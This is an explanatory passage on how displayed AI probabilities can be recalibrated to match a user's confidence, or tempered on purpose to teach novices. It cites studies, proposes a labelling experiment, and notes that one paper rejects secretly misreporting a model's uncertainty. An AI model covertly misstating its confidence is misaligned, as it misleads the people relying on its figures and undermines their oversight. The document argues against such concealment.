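A designer can sometimes adjust probabilities to suit users without making the probabilities false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recalibrated their AI separately for each level of a person's confidence, which improved decisions by about 2 percentage points in their card game. Each recalibrated probability was still meant to match the real frequency among the cases where it appeared. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment between the person's confidence and the AI's can make the best decision rule quicker to learn. Recalibrating this way requires a measure of the person's confidence before anything is displayed, and enough past cases at each confidence level to estimate the frequencies.

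Teaching is harder to reconcile with accuracy, because a tempered display has to differ from the calibrated one. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the teaching signal separate from the calibrated probability. The calibrated probability should stay available and be accurately disclosed, and any teaching signal should be explicit, serve a specific purpose and be subject to oversight. The paper rejects secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. A training program could follow this advice by labelling its numbers as adjusted for practice and offering the calibrated figures beside them, while the software doctors use for patients displays only calibrated probabilities.

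It is unclear whether novices would still learn from adjusted probabilities if they were told about the adjustment. If they became more cautious because the network's low confidence made the cells seem difficult, telling them that the confidence had been lowered on purpose could remove the effect. If they were copying how the network used the scale, the label might matter less. Labels could also reduce trust, as the warnings about miscalibrated AIs did in the photograph experiment. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of novices the same cautious probabilities, labelling them as adjusted for only one group, and comparing the groups' calibration when they later judge alone.
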